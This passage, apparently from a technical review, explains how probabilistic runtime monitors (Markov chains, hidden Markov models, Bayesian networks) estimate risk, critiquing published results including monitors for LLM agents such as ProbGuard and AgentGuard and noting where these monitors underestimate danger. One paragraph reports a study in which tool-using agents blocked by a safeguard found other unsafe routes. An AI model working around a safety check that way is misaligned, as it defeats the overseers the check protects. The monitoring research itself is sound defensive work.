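The monitor warned before every violation, but its false alarms make the results at the two stricter thresholds hard to trust. At 0.7 it sounded an alarm on every safe run, so the 38.66-second warning is little evidence that it can recognise danger, because a monitor that always sounded its alarm would warn even earlier.

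Only the threshold of 0.3 separated safe runs from unsafe ones, and at that threshold three of the seven warnings came just 0.01 to 0.77 seconds before the violation. Computing one estimate takes about 0.1 seconds, longer than the shortest of these lead times. The researchers suggest running the monitor only every 0.5 to 1 second to save computation, but if it ran once per second, all three warnings could come after the violation. REDriver's strictest setting warned earlier than the monitor at this threshold in three scenarios and later in two, though the comparison is incomplete without REDriver's false-alarm rate.

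A false alarm here means an alarm on a run that ended without a violation. Some of these alarms may still have been correct in the sense of van der Maas and Junges, if the true risk was high enough, but the results do not show whether it was. In the left-turn scenario, the monitor estimated a slow car's collision risk at 47.15% with a clear road ahead and 56.78% when another vehicle had priority. A higher risk in the second case is plausible, and *ProbGuard* describes the estimates as well calibrated. But the experiments measure warning times and alarms and do not compare the estimated risks with how often collisions followed, so they cannot show whether the monitor underestimates the danger.

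On household tasks, the monitor can halt or re-prompt the agent when the probability of safety is low. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published rates, show how much each setting reduces unsafe runs and completed tasks compared with no monitor.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fewer unsafe runs | Fewer completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
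| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Halting runs at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completed tasks by the same proportion. The monitor does better at every threshold, but not by much. At a threshold of 0.9, it prevents 94% of the unsafe outcomes but also loses 82% of the completed tasks.

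Re-prompting prevents far fewer completions. The monitor adds a message to the agent's prompt that names the safety rule, the current state, and the transition behind the prediction, with its probability. For example, if the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86, the message gives it a chance to turn off the stove first.

The warning message also changes the system that the chain describes. The researchers fitted the chain to earlier runs and do not update it during use, so it contains no information about how an agent behaves after a warning. The effect of an intervention can be hard to predict. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions that tool-using agents attempted. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than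 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they found other unsafe routes.

### States that last a long time

In the driving chains, the car stays in its current state from one step to the next with a probability above 99.9%. An ordinary Markov chain describes such long stays badly. If the probability of staying is p, the chain implies that

P(the stay lasts exactly d steps) = p^(d−1) × (1 − p).

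The number of steps the system stays in a state follows a geometric distribution, which is memoryless. If p is the probability of staying at each step, the probability of leaving is always 1 − p, however long the system has been there.

If a traffic light stays green for exactly 30 seconds and a monitor records its colour ten times a second, the light changes once in 300 steps. The fitted chain therefore gives a probability of 1/300 for a change at each step, and about 6% for a change within the next two seconds. The true probability of a change within two seconds is zero for the first 28 seconds and one for the last two. The estimate is about right on average, but it is fifteen times too low for a car approaching at the end of the green phase. The countdown automaton records how long the system has been waiting, but it does not correct this error because the chain's probabilities do not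 depend on that time.

Engineers could remove repeated states by recording a state only when it changes. The horizon would then be measured in state changes instead of seconds, which is of little use for deciding when to brake.

A semi-Markov chain has one set of probabilities for which state comes next and a separate distribution, which can take any shape, for how long the system stays in each state. Bielmeier, Ramsauer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tracepoints to Timeliness*, use such chains to predict delays in real-time Linux, a version of the operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. They estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies. For the time between two events, they fit a mixture of four bell curves, which can represent several typical durations at once. They then simulate many runs of the chain to estimate the distribution of total delays.

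The researchers tested the method on the delay between the moment a task should wake up and the moment it does, recorded 1,000 times a second for five minutes. The longest measured delay was 51.58 microseconds, and the models predicted a longest delay of 53.14 on average, about 3% more. In the first two seconds of data, the longest delay was 45.56 microseconds, but models fitted to only those two seconds predicted 51.16. The models could predict delays longer than any in the data they were fitted to, which a table of observed frequencies cannot do.

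These predictions come without a guarantee. Each predicted maximum is the largest of 10,000 simulated delays, so it depends on how many delays the researchers simulate, and the bell curves have no upper limit. On average, the models slightly overestimated most of the percentiles tested, but not the 99th. Some simulated runs contained sequences of events that are impossible in the real system. Bielmeier and colleagues assume that a duration depends only on the state the system leaves and the one it enters, and that these patterns do not change over time.

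Their method works on stored recordings, and they leave live analysis to future work. A live monitor could use the same idea if each state also included the time already spent in it. The green light would become 300 states, one for each tenth of a second, and the backward calculation would work as before. But each of these states would have only a small share of the data, so the engineers would still need to fit a curve to the durations.

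### Learning from AI agents' traces

Several recent projects learn similar models from AI agents that use software tools. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) fits a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which the probabilities of the next state also depend on the action chosen. The actions are the agent's tool calls, such as "run the tests". The program updates the transition frequencies while the agent works and regularly recomputes the probability of success. Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, using states defined by hand. The work is a proof of concept and does not test whether the probabilities are accurate.

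In later work, Koohestani and colleagues replace the hand-made states with a decision tree, a series of questions about the agent's situation such as "has it written any files yet?". The algorithm chooses the questions that best predict the agent's next tool call, because this doesn't require knowing whether the run succeeded. Two situations that lead to the same tool call but carry different risks can therefore end up in one state. The researchers tested the program on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary traces and 1,000 that contained anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reading to writing, but the ratio check also produced many false alarms. They attribute these to states that are too broad, which they plan to split automatically but have not yet built the means to do so.

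Their risk estimate is also optimistic. They propose a warning when the minimum probability of failure, over all the ways the agent could choose its tools, exceeds a threshold. Suppose one available tool fails with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.05, and the agent picks the second four times out of five. The minimum is 0.001, while the true risk is about 0.04. The warning comes only when even the best choices would probably fail, so it will come late or not at all for an agent that chooses badly. Junges, Torfah and Seshia use the maximum instead, which is conservative when nobody knows how the agent will choose.

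TraceToChain, the program from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, is a tool for assessing an agent after its runs, not a live monitor, but it includes a check that a monitor could use. It fits one chain in which the next step depends on the present state and another in which it also depends on the previous state. It then computes

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well each chain explains the data (the logarithm of the probability it gives them), and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters. The program accepts the simpler chain if the result is positive, which means that the longer memory does not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

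A second check compares how quickly the chain and the recorded runs reach success. In seven simulated agent systems, with half the traces used for fitting and half for testing, the predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. That error is small for a benchmark score but could be large for a safety monitor, since it is five times the robot's risk of collision in N.

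Other projects predict failure without computing the probability of a violation from a chain. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs a finite state machine from an agent's tool calls and other actions, and measures how surprising a new run is under that model. An online version flags failing runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, before they finish. But a high-risk run may not be surprising if the agent often fails in the same way. In one benchmark, a single state machine fitted the traces of four language models, so engineers may be able to keep their states when they change the language model, but the transition probabilities, and therefore the risk, could still differ. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to warn of failure directly from the beginnings of runs, using only the final result of each run as a label. It adds a compact symbolic model to help people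 diagnose what went wrong.

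## Learning a hidden Markov model when the state cannot be seen

A drone's log might contain only two kinds of event, "within 100 metres of the destination" and "position sent to the control tower". Zhou and colleagues point out that these seemingly unrelated events may be connected, because mountains or interference can block messages between the drone and the tower, and a drone that misses its instructions may stray from its route. The log does not record the interference, but an HMM can represent it as a hidden state.

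An HMM consists of three sets of probabilities. π(i) is the probability that a run starts in hidden state i, T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and O(i, y) is the probability of observing y in state i. How engineers estimate them depends on whether the hidden states were visible during training.

### Counting, if the training runs include the hidden state

Some states are hidden only after deployment. A simulator can record where the robot is, and a test car can carry instruments that customers' cars lack. Engineers can then count steps as they would for a Markov chain. They also need a table of how often each reading occurred in each state. If the robot spent 200 recorded steps in N and its distance sensor read "far" in 10 of them, O(N, far) is 0.05.

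Counting gives each hidden state a known meaning, so engineers can assign a risk to a state such as "off the road". It also gives ordinary confidence limits for each estimated probability. But the engineers must choose the right states beforehand, and the sensor errors in the simulator must match those in the field.

If no recording contains the hidden states, an algorithm has to infer them from the observations, and the states it finds have no labels to show which of them means "off the road". The safety requirement therefore has to refer to something observable, such as a collision signal or an error message.

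### Baum–Welch, step by step

The Baum–Welch algorithm looks for the probabilities that make the recorded observations as likely as possible. It replaces the missing counts with expected counts, which it computes from a guess at the model. It then uses these counts to improve the guess, and repeats.

Suppose the robot's distance sensor reads only "far" or "close", and the engineers want a model with two hidden states, A and B. They first guess that a run starts in each state with probability 0.5, and that the robot moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.4. They also guess that the sensor reads "close" with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. One recorded run is far, close, close.

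A forward pass through the run computes α, the joint probability of the readings so far and the present state:

α₁(i) = π(i) × O(i, y₁), and α_{t+1}(j) = O(j, y_{t+1}) × Σ α_t(i) × T(i, j), summed over all states i.

A backward pass computes β, the probability of the readings still to come, given the present state. It starts from 1 at the last moment:

β_t(i) = Σ T(i, j) × O(j, y_{t+1}) × β_{t+1}(j), summed over all states j.

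At the first moment, α is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, while β is 0.141 for A and 0.294 for B. The product of α and β is 0.0563 for A and 0.0294 for B. Dividing each product by their sum gives the probability of each state at that moment, given the whole run.

| Moment | Reading | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 2 | close | 0.27 | 0.73 |
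| 3 | close | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The algorithm finds the probability of each step in a similar way. The robot moved from A to B between the first and second moments with probability 0.42, and between the second and third with probability 0.13, so the expected number of steps from A to B is 0.55. The expected number of steps from A to anywhere is 0.66 + 0.27 = 0.93. Their ratio, 0.60, replaces the guess of 0.2 for T(A, B). The same procedure changes the probability of reading "close" in state B from 0.80 to 0.81.

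In real training, the algorithm adds up the expected counts from all the runs before each update and stops when the likelihood of the data no longer rises.

### Starting values and the number of states

Each update raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the model even though a very different model would fit better. Babaee, Gurfinkel and Fischmeister warn in *Prevent* (2018), which introduced the monitoring tool of the same name, that the result is highly sensitive to the starting values. In the extreme case where all starting probabilities are equal, the two states have identical expected counts, and no number of updates will separate them. Training therefore usually starts from random values.

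For the die simulated by coin flips, Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's thesis fitted an HMM with 11 hidden states to the same 1,000 runs that had produced an accurate Markov chain. On a short test trace, the chain's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.00005 and the HMM's had one of 0.01, or typical errors of 0.007 and 0.1. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee attributes the HMM's larger error to a local maximum. Two hidden states both produced "tails, undecided", and training had not fully separated the situations they stood for.

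A common remedy is to train from many random starts and keep the model with the highest likelihood. Engineers can also fix some entries at zero if they know that a step or an observation is impossible. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, note that this can speed up training and help it find the global maximum. But a wrong zero is a serious problem for a safety monitor, because training cannot correct it. The expected count of a step is proportional to its current probability, so an entry that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data contain.

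Even the global maximum of the likelihood may not give the best model for predicting danger. The likelihood depends on every observation, and most observations come from uneventful operation. A model can therefore reach a high likelihood by describing ordinary behaviour in detail while merging the few situations that precede a failure.

The engineers must also choose the number of hidden states. More states always allow at least as good a fit, so the likelihood alone cannot settle the question. Babaee and his co-authors use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for size:

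BIC = ln(N) × (M² + M × K) − 2L,

where N is the number of training samples, M the number of hidden states, K the number of possible observations and L the logarithm of the likelihood. They train models of several sizes and keep the one with the lowest score.

The penalty can exclude a rare but dangerous state from the model. With two possible readings, going from two hidden states to three raises the number of parameters from 8 to 15. With 1,000 runs, this adds 7 × ln(1,000), or about 48, to the score, so L must rise by more than 24 to justify the third state. Suppose the third state represents a fault that occurred in three runs, and adding it makes each of those runs a thousand times more likely under the model. L then rises by 3 × ln(1,000), or about 21. This is too little, so the criterion selects the two-state model, in which the fault shares a state with harmless behaviour. With a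 fourth such run, it would have selected three states.

### From observations to a risk

Once the model is fitted, the monitor estimates the present state from the trace by forward filtering, which uses only the forward pass. After each reading, it updates α and divides by the total to get the belief. The last row of the table above shows that after far, close, close, the robot is in B with probability 0.76. The monitor then uses the belief to weight the stored risks of the states, as described earlier. Cleaveland and colleagues likewise compute the risks at design time and combine them with a distribution over states at run time.

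The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most likely path through the hidden states. It differs from the forward pass in one operation, taking the largest term where the forward pass takes the sum:

v_{t+1}(j) = O(j, y_{t+1}) × max v_t(i) × T(i, j), over all states i.

A Viterbi monitor takes the last state of the best path and looks up the risk of that state, ignoring all others. If the belief is 0.6 on a state with risk 0.01 and 0.4 on a state with risk 0.30, the expected risk is

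0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.126.

A monitor that keeps only the likelier state reports 0.01, less than a twelfth of the expected risk, and so misses the danger if the alarm threshold is 0.1. If the two states' probabilities were swapped, the expected risk would be 0.184 and the monitor would report 0.30. A single-state estimate can therefore be too high or too low. The dangerous error, underestimating the risk, occurs when the riskier state is the less likely one, as it usually is in a system that mostly works.

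The last state of the most likely path may not be the most likely present state. In the car example from van der Maas and Junges, three paths fit the readings dry, icy, icy if we assume that a car that leaves the road never returns. At the two icy readings, the car was on ice both times (probability 9/22), on ice and then off the road (9/22), or off the road both times (4/22). The car is now off the road with probability 13/22, but the two most likely paths are tied, and one of them ends on ice. If the algorithm chooses that path, the monitor reports that the car is still on the road.

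Babaee and his co-authors chose Viterbi partly for speed. The thesis gives the time to compute the full distribution as proportional to M³ times the length of the trace, but this assumes that the monitor starts again from the first observation for each state. A monitor that keeps its last belief needs about M² multiplications per observation, or 361 for a model with 19 states. This is consistent with the complexity that Stoller and colleagues give for the forward algorithm. A Viterbi update also compares M² products, so computing the full distribution, which gives the more accurate estimate, takes little extra time.

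For safety requirements with a finite horizon, Babaee and colleagues also call their Viterbi monitor "threshold conservative", a term they take from a 2008 paper by Sistla and Srinivas. The thesis repeats the remark but says only "conservative". Neither remark comes with a proof. Whatever the term means in the 2008 paper, the monitor is not conservative trace by trace, because it can report 0.01 when the model's own risk is 0.126. It also does not meet the averaged condition in general. If it reports 0.01 only in situations like that one, violations will follow in 12.6% of cases, even if every probability in the model is correct.

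Forward filtering removes the error of the single-state estimate, but the belief is still only as good as the fitted model, and it can magnify small errors. Suppose a fault is present at one moment in 1,000, and a certain code appears in the log at 90% of faulty moments and 0.1% of healthy ones. When the code appears, the fault is present with probability

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 0.47.

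Now suppose the training data contained 200 healthy moments and the code happened to appear at one of them. The engineers would estimate its frequency in healthy operation at 0.5%, and the same calculation would put the probability of a fault at 0.15. An error of 0.004 in one entry would thus reduce that estimate by two thirds. The chance that the code appears at least once in 200 healthy moments is almost one in five.

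### Prevent's two case studies

*Prevent* combines Baum–Welch, BIC and Viterbi with the product model and lookup table described for Markov chains. Babaee and colleagues tested it on the dining philosophers and on the hexacopter.

In the first study, the monitor observes one philosopher and predicts whether it will eat within the horizon. The researchers trained each HMM on 100 samples of a program with three to ten philosophers. They used BIC to select the number of hidden states, which ranged from 10 to 17. On 100 test samples, the average error ranged from 0.80 to 1.75 steps, and the philosopher's average wait for its next meal ranged from about 3 to 10 steps.

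An error of about one step sounds small, but the measure behind it says little about risk. Let λ be the number of steps until the philosopher next eats, and p the monitor's probability that it will eat within the horizon. The researchers define the error as

λ − λ × p = λ × (1 − p).

They call it a minimum error because it is a lower bound. A monitor that always output p = 1 would have an error of zero, even though it would be the least conservative monitor possible for a philosopher at risk of starving. The error is undefined where no meal follows, so the evaluation also leaves out the part of each trace after the last meal. Those parts would show whether the monitor recognises starvation. The horizon is three times the average wait, so the monitor cannot detect waits much longer than that.

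The researchers constructed one further trace in which the philosopher starves. For 33 steps it tries to get a fork, and after that it keeps picking one up and dropping it. At step 35, just after it picks up a fork, the more pessimistic of two models puts its chance of eating within the horizon at 98%. By step 57, after more failed attempts, the estimate has fallen to 80%. The decline shows that hidden states can retain some information about earlier failures. It is unclear whether 80% was a reasonable estimate, because a constructed trace does not show how often such a philosopher would go on to eat.

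In the hexacopter study, the monitor's output fell to zero on a sequence of system calls that was absent from the training data. The Viterbi formula shows how this can happen. If the model gives an observation zero probability after everything that came before, every score becomes zero and stays zero unless the monitor restarts its estimate. Forward filtering has the same weakness because it would have to divide zero by zero.

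Babaee and colleagues recommend more training data, which makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. Engineers can also give every observation a small minimum probability in every state, which keeps the scores above zero, or have the monitor report its highest risk until it has recovered a plausible state.

In both studies, the researchers trained models on runs of a system that was already in trouble, which they say tends to produce false alarms. They suggest training some models on good runs and others on bad ones, and using whichever is more likely to have produced the current trace.

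Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, show when such a choice can succeed. They call two HMMs distinguishable if, for any error rate above zero, some monitor can read a single run and identify which HMM produced it with at most that error rate. Two different models may still be indistinguishable. Suppose a run starts with the reading "close" with probability 0.9 in the bad model and 0.1 in the good one, and the models are identical from then on. Only the first reading helps tell them apart, so a monitor that relies on it will be wrong one time in ten, however long it watches. Kiefer and Sistla prove that two HMMs are distinguishable exactly when the total variation distance between their distributions over observation sequences is 1, and that this can be checked in polynomial time.

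If the two models are distinguishable, one can construct a monitor that raises an alarm with probability one when the run comes from the faulty model. When the run comes from the healthy model, the monitor stays silent forever with a probability as close to one as the engineers wish. The bound on the expected number of observations before a correct alarm grows logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls, so going from one false alarm in 100 runs to one in 10,000 roughly doubles the bound. The result assumes that both models are exactly right, and it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will come before an accident.

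### Gaps in the trace

Before *Prevent*, researchers had used HMMs for a different purpose, to reconstruct events that a monitor had missed. Monitoring slows a program down, so some monitors skip events to save time. Suppose a requirement says that every event a must eventually be followed by an event c, and the recorded trace is a, b, c, a, b, c. The trace meets the requirement, but the program may not have, because the monitor could have skipped an a after the last c.

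Stoller and colleagues compute the probability that the whole run, including the missing part, meets the requirement. They extend the forward algorithm to track pairs of states, one from the hidden Markov model and one from the automaton for the requirement. An observed event moves the automaton in a known way. Inside a gap, the algorithm considers every event that could have occurred and weights each by its probability in the model. If the length of the gap is unknown, the engineers supply a distribution over lengths.

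Their case study is a software model of a Mars rover, in which every command to an instrument should eventually succeed without first failing. In their example HMM, dispatching a command leads with probability 0.93 to a state that emits a success event 97% of the time and a failure event 3% of the time. If the monitor observes a dispatch and misses the next event, that event was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90, a failure with probability 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.03, and neither with probability 0.07. The researchers report that the method was highly accurate in simulated sampling, and much better than ignoring the gaps.

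Predicting h steps ahead is the same calculation as filling a gap of length h at the end of the trace, but it needs a more accurate model. Stoller and colleagues note that a considerably less accurate HMM is good enough for filling gaps, where the events on either side limit what can have happened. A prediction has no later observations to correct it, so the model's errors directly affect the estimated risk.

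Some systems have too many hidden states for the monitor to update the probability of every one. A particle filter instead keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles. At each step it moves every particle at random according to the model and favours those that fit the new observation. The proportion of particles in a state approximates that state's probability. The project summary *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors that estimate the state this way. It names particle depletion, where too few particles remain in states that matter, as a particular difficulty when the system has many modes of operation.

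Rare states are the main concern for a conservative monitor. If the car is off the road with probability 0.001 and the filter draws 100 independent particles, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will be off the road, and the monitor will then detect no danger. The usual solution is to add particles, which takes more computing time. The project instead simplifies the filter by using regularities in the system's structure.

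### Choices that have no probabilities

HMMs give every event a probability, including events that depend on someone's decision. In the runway example of Junges and colleagues, the driver of the maintenance vehicle may wait or cross, and past recordings may be a poor guide to what this driver will do. Their model, a Markov decision process, leaves such choices open. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any pattern of choices σ could produce, given the trace τ:

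R(τ) = max over σ of Σ P_σ(s | τ) × r(s), summed over all states s,

where r(s) is the risk of state s.

Filtering can take much more computation when the model leaves choices open. With fixed probabilities, a trace leads to one belief, but with two options at each step, the number of possible beliefs can double with every observation, reaching 1,024 after ten. Junges and colleagues discard any belief that is a mixture of others, because its risk can't exceed that of the riskiest belief in the mixture. This helps in practice, but the number of beliefs still grows exponentially in the worst case.

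Their alternative unrolls the model along the observed trace, removes what contradicts the observations, and uses model checking to compute the highest possible risk without tracking beliefs. The computing time grows only polynomially. In their experiments, the method handled a variety of models, although filtering remained competitive on some.

Taking the maximum protects the monitor against wrong assumptions about the driver, but it can also make the sensor useless. Suppose the driver alone decides whether to cross, and the camera misreads one picture in ten. After ten pictures of an empty runway, the vehicle is very probably not there. But the maximum also covers the case where the driver crossed, in which the vehicle is certainly on the runway and the camera was wrong ten times. The monitor must therefore report the full risk of a vehicle on the runway. To lower the estimate, the engineers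 would have to restrict the driver's choices or assign them probabilities, and the estimate would then depend on those assumptions being correct.

The probabilities that remain in the model still need to be right. Junges and colleagues take the model as given, so their estimate is conservative about the choices but not about transition or sensor probabilities fitted to too little data. Interval HMMs, developed later, account for uncertainty in those probabilities.

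### Verifying the monitor against the model

A monitor that updates a belief needs memory and computing time while the system runs, and the monitor's behaviour is hard to inspect. Van der Maas and Junges replace it with a finite automaton that reads observations and either raises an alarm or does not. For example, the automaton might raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row. All the probability calculations take place before the system runs.

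Their program learns the automaton from a known HMM. It selects traces, computes the risk of each by filtering or model checking, and builds the smallest automaton it can that classifies them correctly. Then it searches for a trace that the automaton misclassifies. If it finds one, it adds that trace to the set and builds a better automaton. If an exhaustive search finds none, the automaton is correct for every trace up to the chosen length.

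There are too many traces to list, so the program treats each observation as a choice and searches for a sequence of choices that leads to a high risk without an alarm. An existing tool for synthesising probabilistic systems can rule out large groups of sequences at once. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their prototype nevertheless produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² traces. It handled HMMs with thousands of states and up to a hundred different observations, and monitors with more than a hundred states.

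For the given HMM, this guarantee is stronger than any number of tests. It rules out errors that engineers introduce when they turn the model into an alarm. For example, a monitor that relied on the most likely state and missed an unsafe trace would fail the check. The guarantee also holds for each trace, so it does not depend on how often each situation occurs.

The proof does not cover whether the HMM matches the real system. In the car model, the car is off the road with probability 0.1 after a dry reading followed by an icy one. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so the verified monitor correctly stays silent. If the engineers had fitted the model to data from a mild winter and the true probability were 0.3, the monitor would miss an alarm, even though the proof would still be valid. The guarantee also excludes traces longer than the chosen limit and observations that the HMM treats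 as impossible.

Engineers could allow for errors in the model by verifying the monitor against a lower threshold. If they knew that the model never understates the risk of a trace by more than 0.05, they could require an alarm whenever the computed risk exceeds 0.20, and every trace with a true risk above 0.25 would then raise an alarm. But that bound must hold for the risk conditioned on the trace, and it does not follow directly from a bound on the errors in the model's individual entries. In the fault code example, an error of 0.004 in one entry lowered the computed probability of a fault by 0.32.

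## Learning a Bayesian network over events and requirements

Unlike a Markov chain or an HMM, a Bayesian network can describe a run as a whole. Each variable then records one fact about the run, such as whether the battery ran low or whether the mission failed. Once the value of one variable is known, the monitor recomputes the probabilities of the others.

Suppose engineers have recorded 1,000 drone missions. The battery ran low in 100 of them, and 30 of those missions failed. Of the other 900, nine failed. Before the monitor has observed anything, the estimated risk of failure is 39/1,000, or 0.039. It rises to 30/100 = 0.30 once the battery is low, and falls to 9/900 = 0.01 once a low battery has been ruled out for the rest of the mission. These figures cover the whole mission, so the monitor needs no prediction horizon. The same counts can be used for diagnosis. If a mission failed, the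 probability that its battery ran low is 30/39, or 0.77.

### Learning the edges and filling the tables

Two yes/no variables need no special model, but 20 of them have more than a million combinations of values. A Bayesian network avoids storing a probability for each combination, because the table for each variable depends only on its "parents", the variables whose arrows (edges) point to it:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

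Structure learning decides which edges the network has, and a common method is hill climbing. The algorithm tries every change to a single edge (adding, removing or reversing it), makes the one that most improves a score, and repeats until no change helps. The score is often BIC, which engineers also use to choose the number of hidden states in an HMM. With N runs, an edge that adds d parameters must raise the log-likelihood by more than d × ln(N)/2. In the drone example, an edge between battery and failure adds one parameter, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3.5. It raises it by about 53, so the algorithm keeps the edge.

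The engineers then fill the tables by counting, as with a Markov chain. For each combination of the parents' values, they compute how often each value of the variable occurred.

### Updating after an observation

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 missions met a strong headwind. The battery ran low in 60 of these and in 40 of the other 800. The learned network has an edge from headwind to battery and another from battery to failure. If the monitor detects a headwind but does not yet know whether the battery will run low, it adds up both possibilities:

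P(failure | headwind) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.097.

If the battery then runs low, the risk becomes 0.30, and the headwind no longer affects it. In larger networks, the variable elimination algorithm sums over the unknown variables one at a time and reuses intermediate results.

The monitor can use an answer only once it is final. The answer to "did the battery run low?" may stay open until the end of the mission, because a battery that is healthy halfway through can still run low later. Engineers can instead ask questions with a deadline, such as "did the battery run low in the first ten minutes?". Without a deadline, the monitor ignores the fact that an event has not happened yet, even when a drone is long overdue at a checkpoint.

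### A network learned from simulated runs

*From Statistical Model Checking to Run-Time Monitoring Using a Bayesian Network Approach* (Jaeger, Larsen and Tibo, 2020) starts from a stochastic timed automaton, a finite-state model with random waiting times and choices, and with clocks that limit when it can change state. The usual way to query such a model is statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and counts how often a property holds. A live monitor needs probabilities given what it has already observed. Only the simulated runs that match those observations can be used to estimate them, which makes the method too slow for live monitoring.

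The method therefore simulates the runs in advance and learns a network from them, using hill climbing, BIC and frequency tables. In the introductory example, a car must cross a bridge and a ship must pass under it, but the bridge cannot serve both at once. Small automata record which vehicle reaches each of four points first. In the network learned from 10,000 simulated runs, the order of arrival at the waiting point adds no information once the order of arrival at the bridge is known. In one run, the probability that the car would finish first started at 0.57. It rose to 0.87 when the car reached the waiting point first, then fell to 0.01 when the ship reached the bridge first.

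Jaeger and colleagues write of "updating" the probabilities at run time, by which they mean conditioning on new observations. They learn the network's edges and probability tables only once, before deployment, so the network does not adapt if the system wears out or its surroundings change.

They tested the method on three scenarios. The first was a more detailed version of the bridge, with arrival times divided into eight intervals, where a query took 0.08 seconds on average. The second had three people sharing the four sections of a newspaper, each in a fixed order, and a query took about 0.04 seconds. The third was a general model of processes that compete for resources, which they used to measure how the method scales. The table compares the method with statistical model checking at two confidence interval widths.

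| Processes and resources | Properties | Edges learned | Learning time | Query, network | Query, model checking (0.1) | Query, model checking (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 30 | 14 | 38 s | 0.053 s | 0.13 s | 1.60 s |
| 10 of each | 110 | 16 | 373 s | 0.060 s | 0.52 s | 8.22 s |
| 20 of each | 420 | 22 | 1,914 s | 0.061 s | 3.68 s | over 5 min |

At a width of 0.001, model checking exceeded the five-minute limit for all three systems. Even that width might not match the network's accuracy. The tool cannot estimate a conditional probability directly, so the researchers divided one estimate by another, which gives a wide interval when the observations are rare.

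The accuracy test compared estimates of the probability that the car would finish first, given four observed arrival times. It used one rare combination of times, which occurred in 1,177 of a million runs, and one common combination, which occurred in 6,147. Ten batches of a million runs supplied the true probabilities. The network needed far fewer runs to approach these values than the point estimates from model checking did, especially for the rare combination. Only about 12 in 10,000 runs match the rare combination exactly, which leaves little data for a method that counts matching runs, while the network can also learn from runs that match only in part.

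This advantage depends on the learned independences being correct. The test covered only two combinations and no rare failures. It also used the timed automaton as the ground truth, so it could not reveal errors in the automaton.

### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same variables at every time step, with edges within a step and from one step to the next. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes an HMM as the special case with one state variable and one observation variable.

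Splitting the state into several variables can greatly reduce the number of probabilities to learn. If a drone has ten possible faults, each present or absent, an HMM needs 1,024 hidden states and more than a million transition probabilities. If each fault depends only on the previous values of itself and two others, the dynamic network needs a table of eight rows per fault, or 80 probabilities in all.

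Bartocci and Grosu describe a network that includes the program, the automaton for its requirement and the observations. After a gap in monitoring, the monitor can make a low-overhead observation of part of the program's state, called a peek event. Because the program's state and the automaton's state are correlated, the peek event also helps the monitor infer the automaton's state. Bartocci and Grosu use the network to estimate the present state, whereas Jaeger and colleagues forecast properties of the complete run.

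### Networks for robots, cars and drones

Some of the networks that engineers use for runtime risk come from data, while others mostly record the judgement of experts.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, learned both the edges and the probability tables from simulated runs of a robot stacking cubes. They found the edges with the PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are independent, and assumed that the resulting graph was correct. When the network predicts a failure, the robot searches for the nearest alternative with a high enough probability of success. This reduced the error rate by 97% for single cubes. For stacks of three, where a badly placed first cube may cause a failure only later, it prevented about 75% of the errors.

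Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, learned a network that links time, place, crowding, obstacles, speed and battery use. They collected an hour of simulated data for each of two conference scenarios. For a simulated airport, they kept the edges and refitted the probability tables to two minutes of new observations. Unlike conditioning, refitting changes the network's probabilities. Two minutes of data may be enough to estimate ordinary crowding, which the robot uses to plan its route, but would seldom include a rare hazard.

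Castri and colleagues also separate observing a speed from choosing one. A robot may be slow because obstacles are in its way, so a low observed speed is evidence of obstacles, while a low chosen speed is not. For battery use L, speed S and obstacles O, they therefore replace P(O | S) with P(O):

P(L | do(S)) = Σ P(L | S, O) × P(O), summed over the values of O.

The difference between correlation and causation matters when a monitor recommends an action. Replacing the drone's low battery reduces the risk from 0.30 to 0.01 only if the low battery causes the failures. If the cause is something else that also drains the battery, the risk may stay high.

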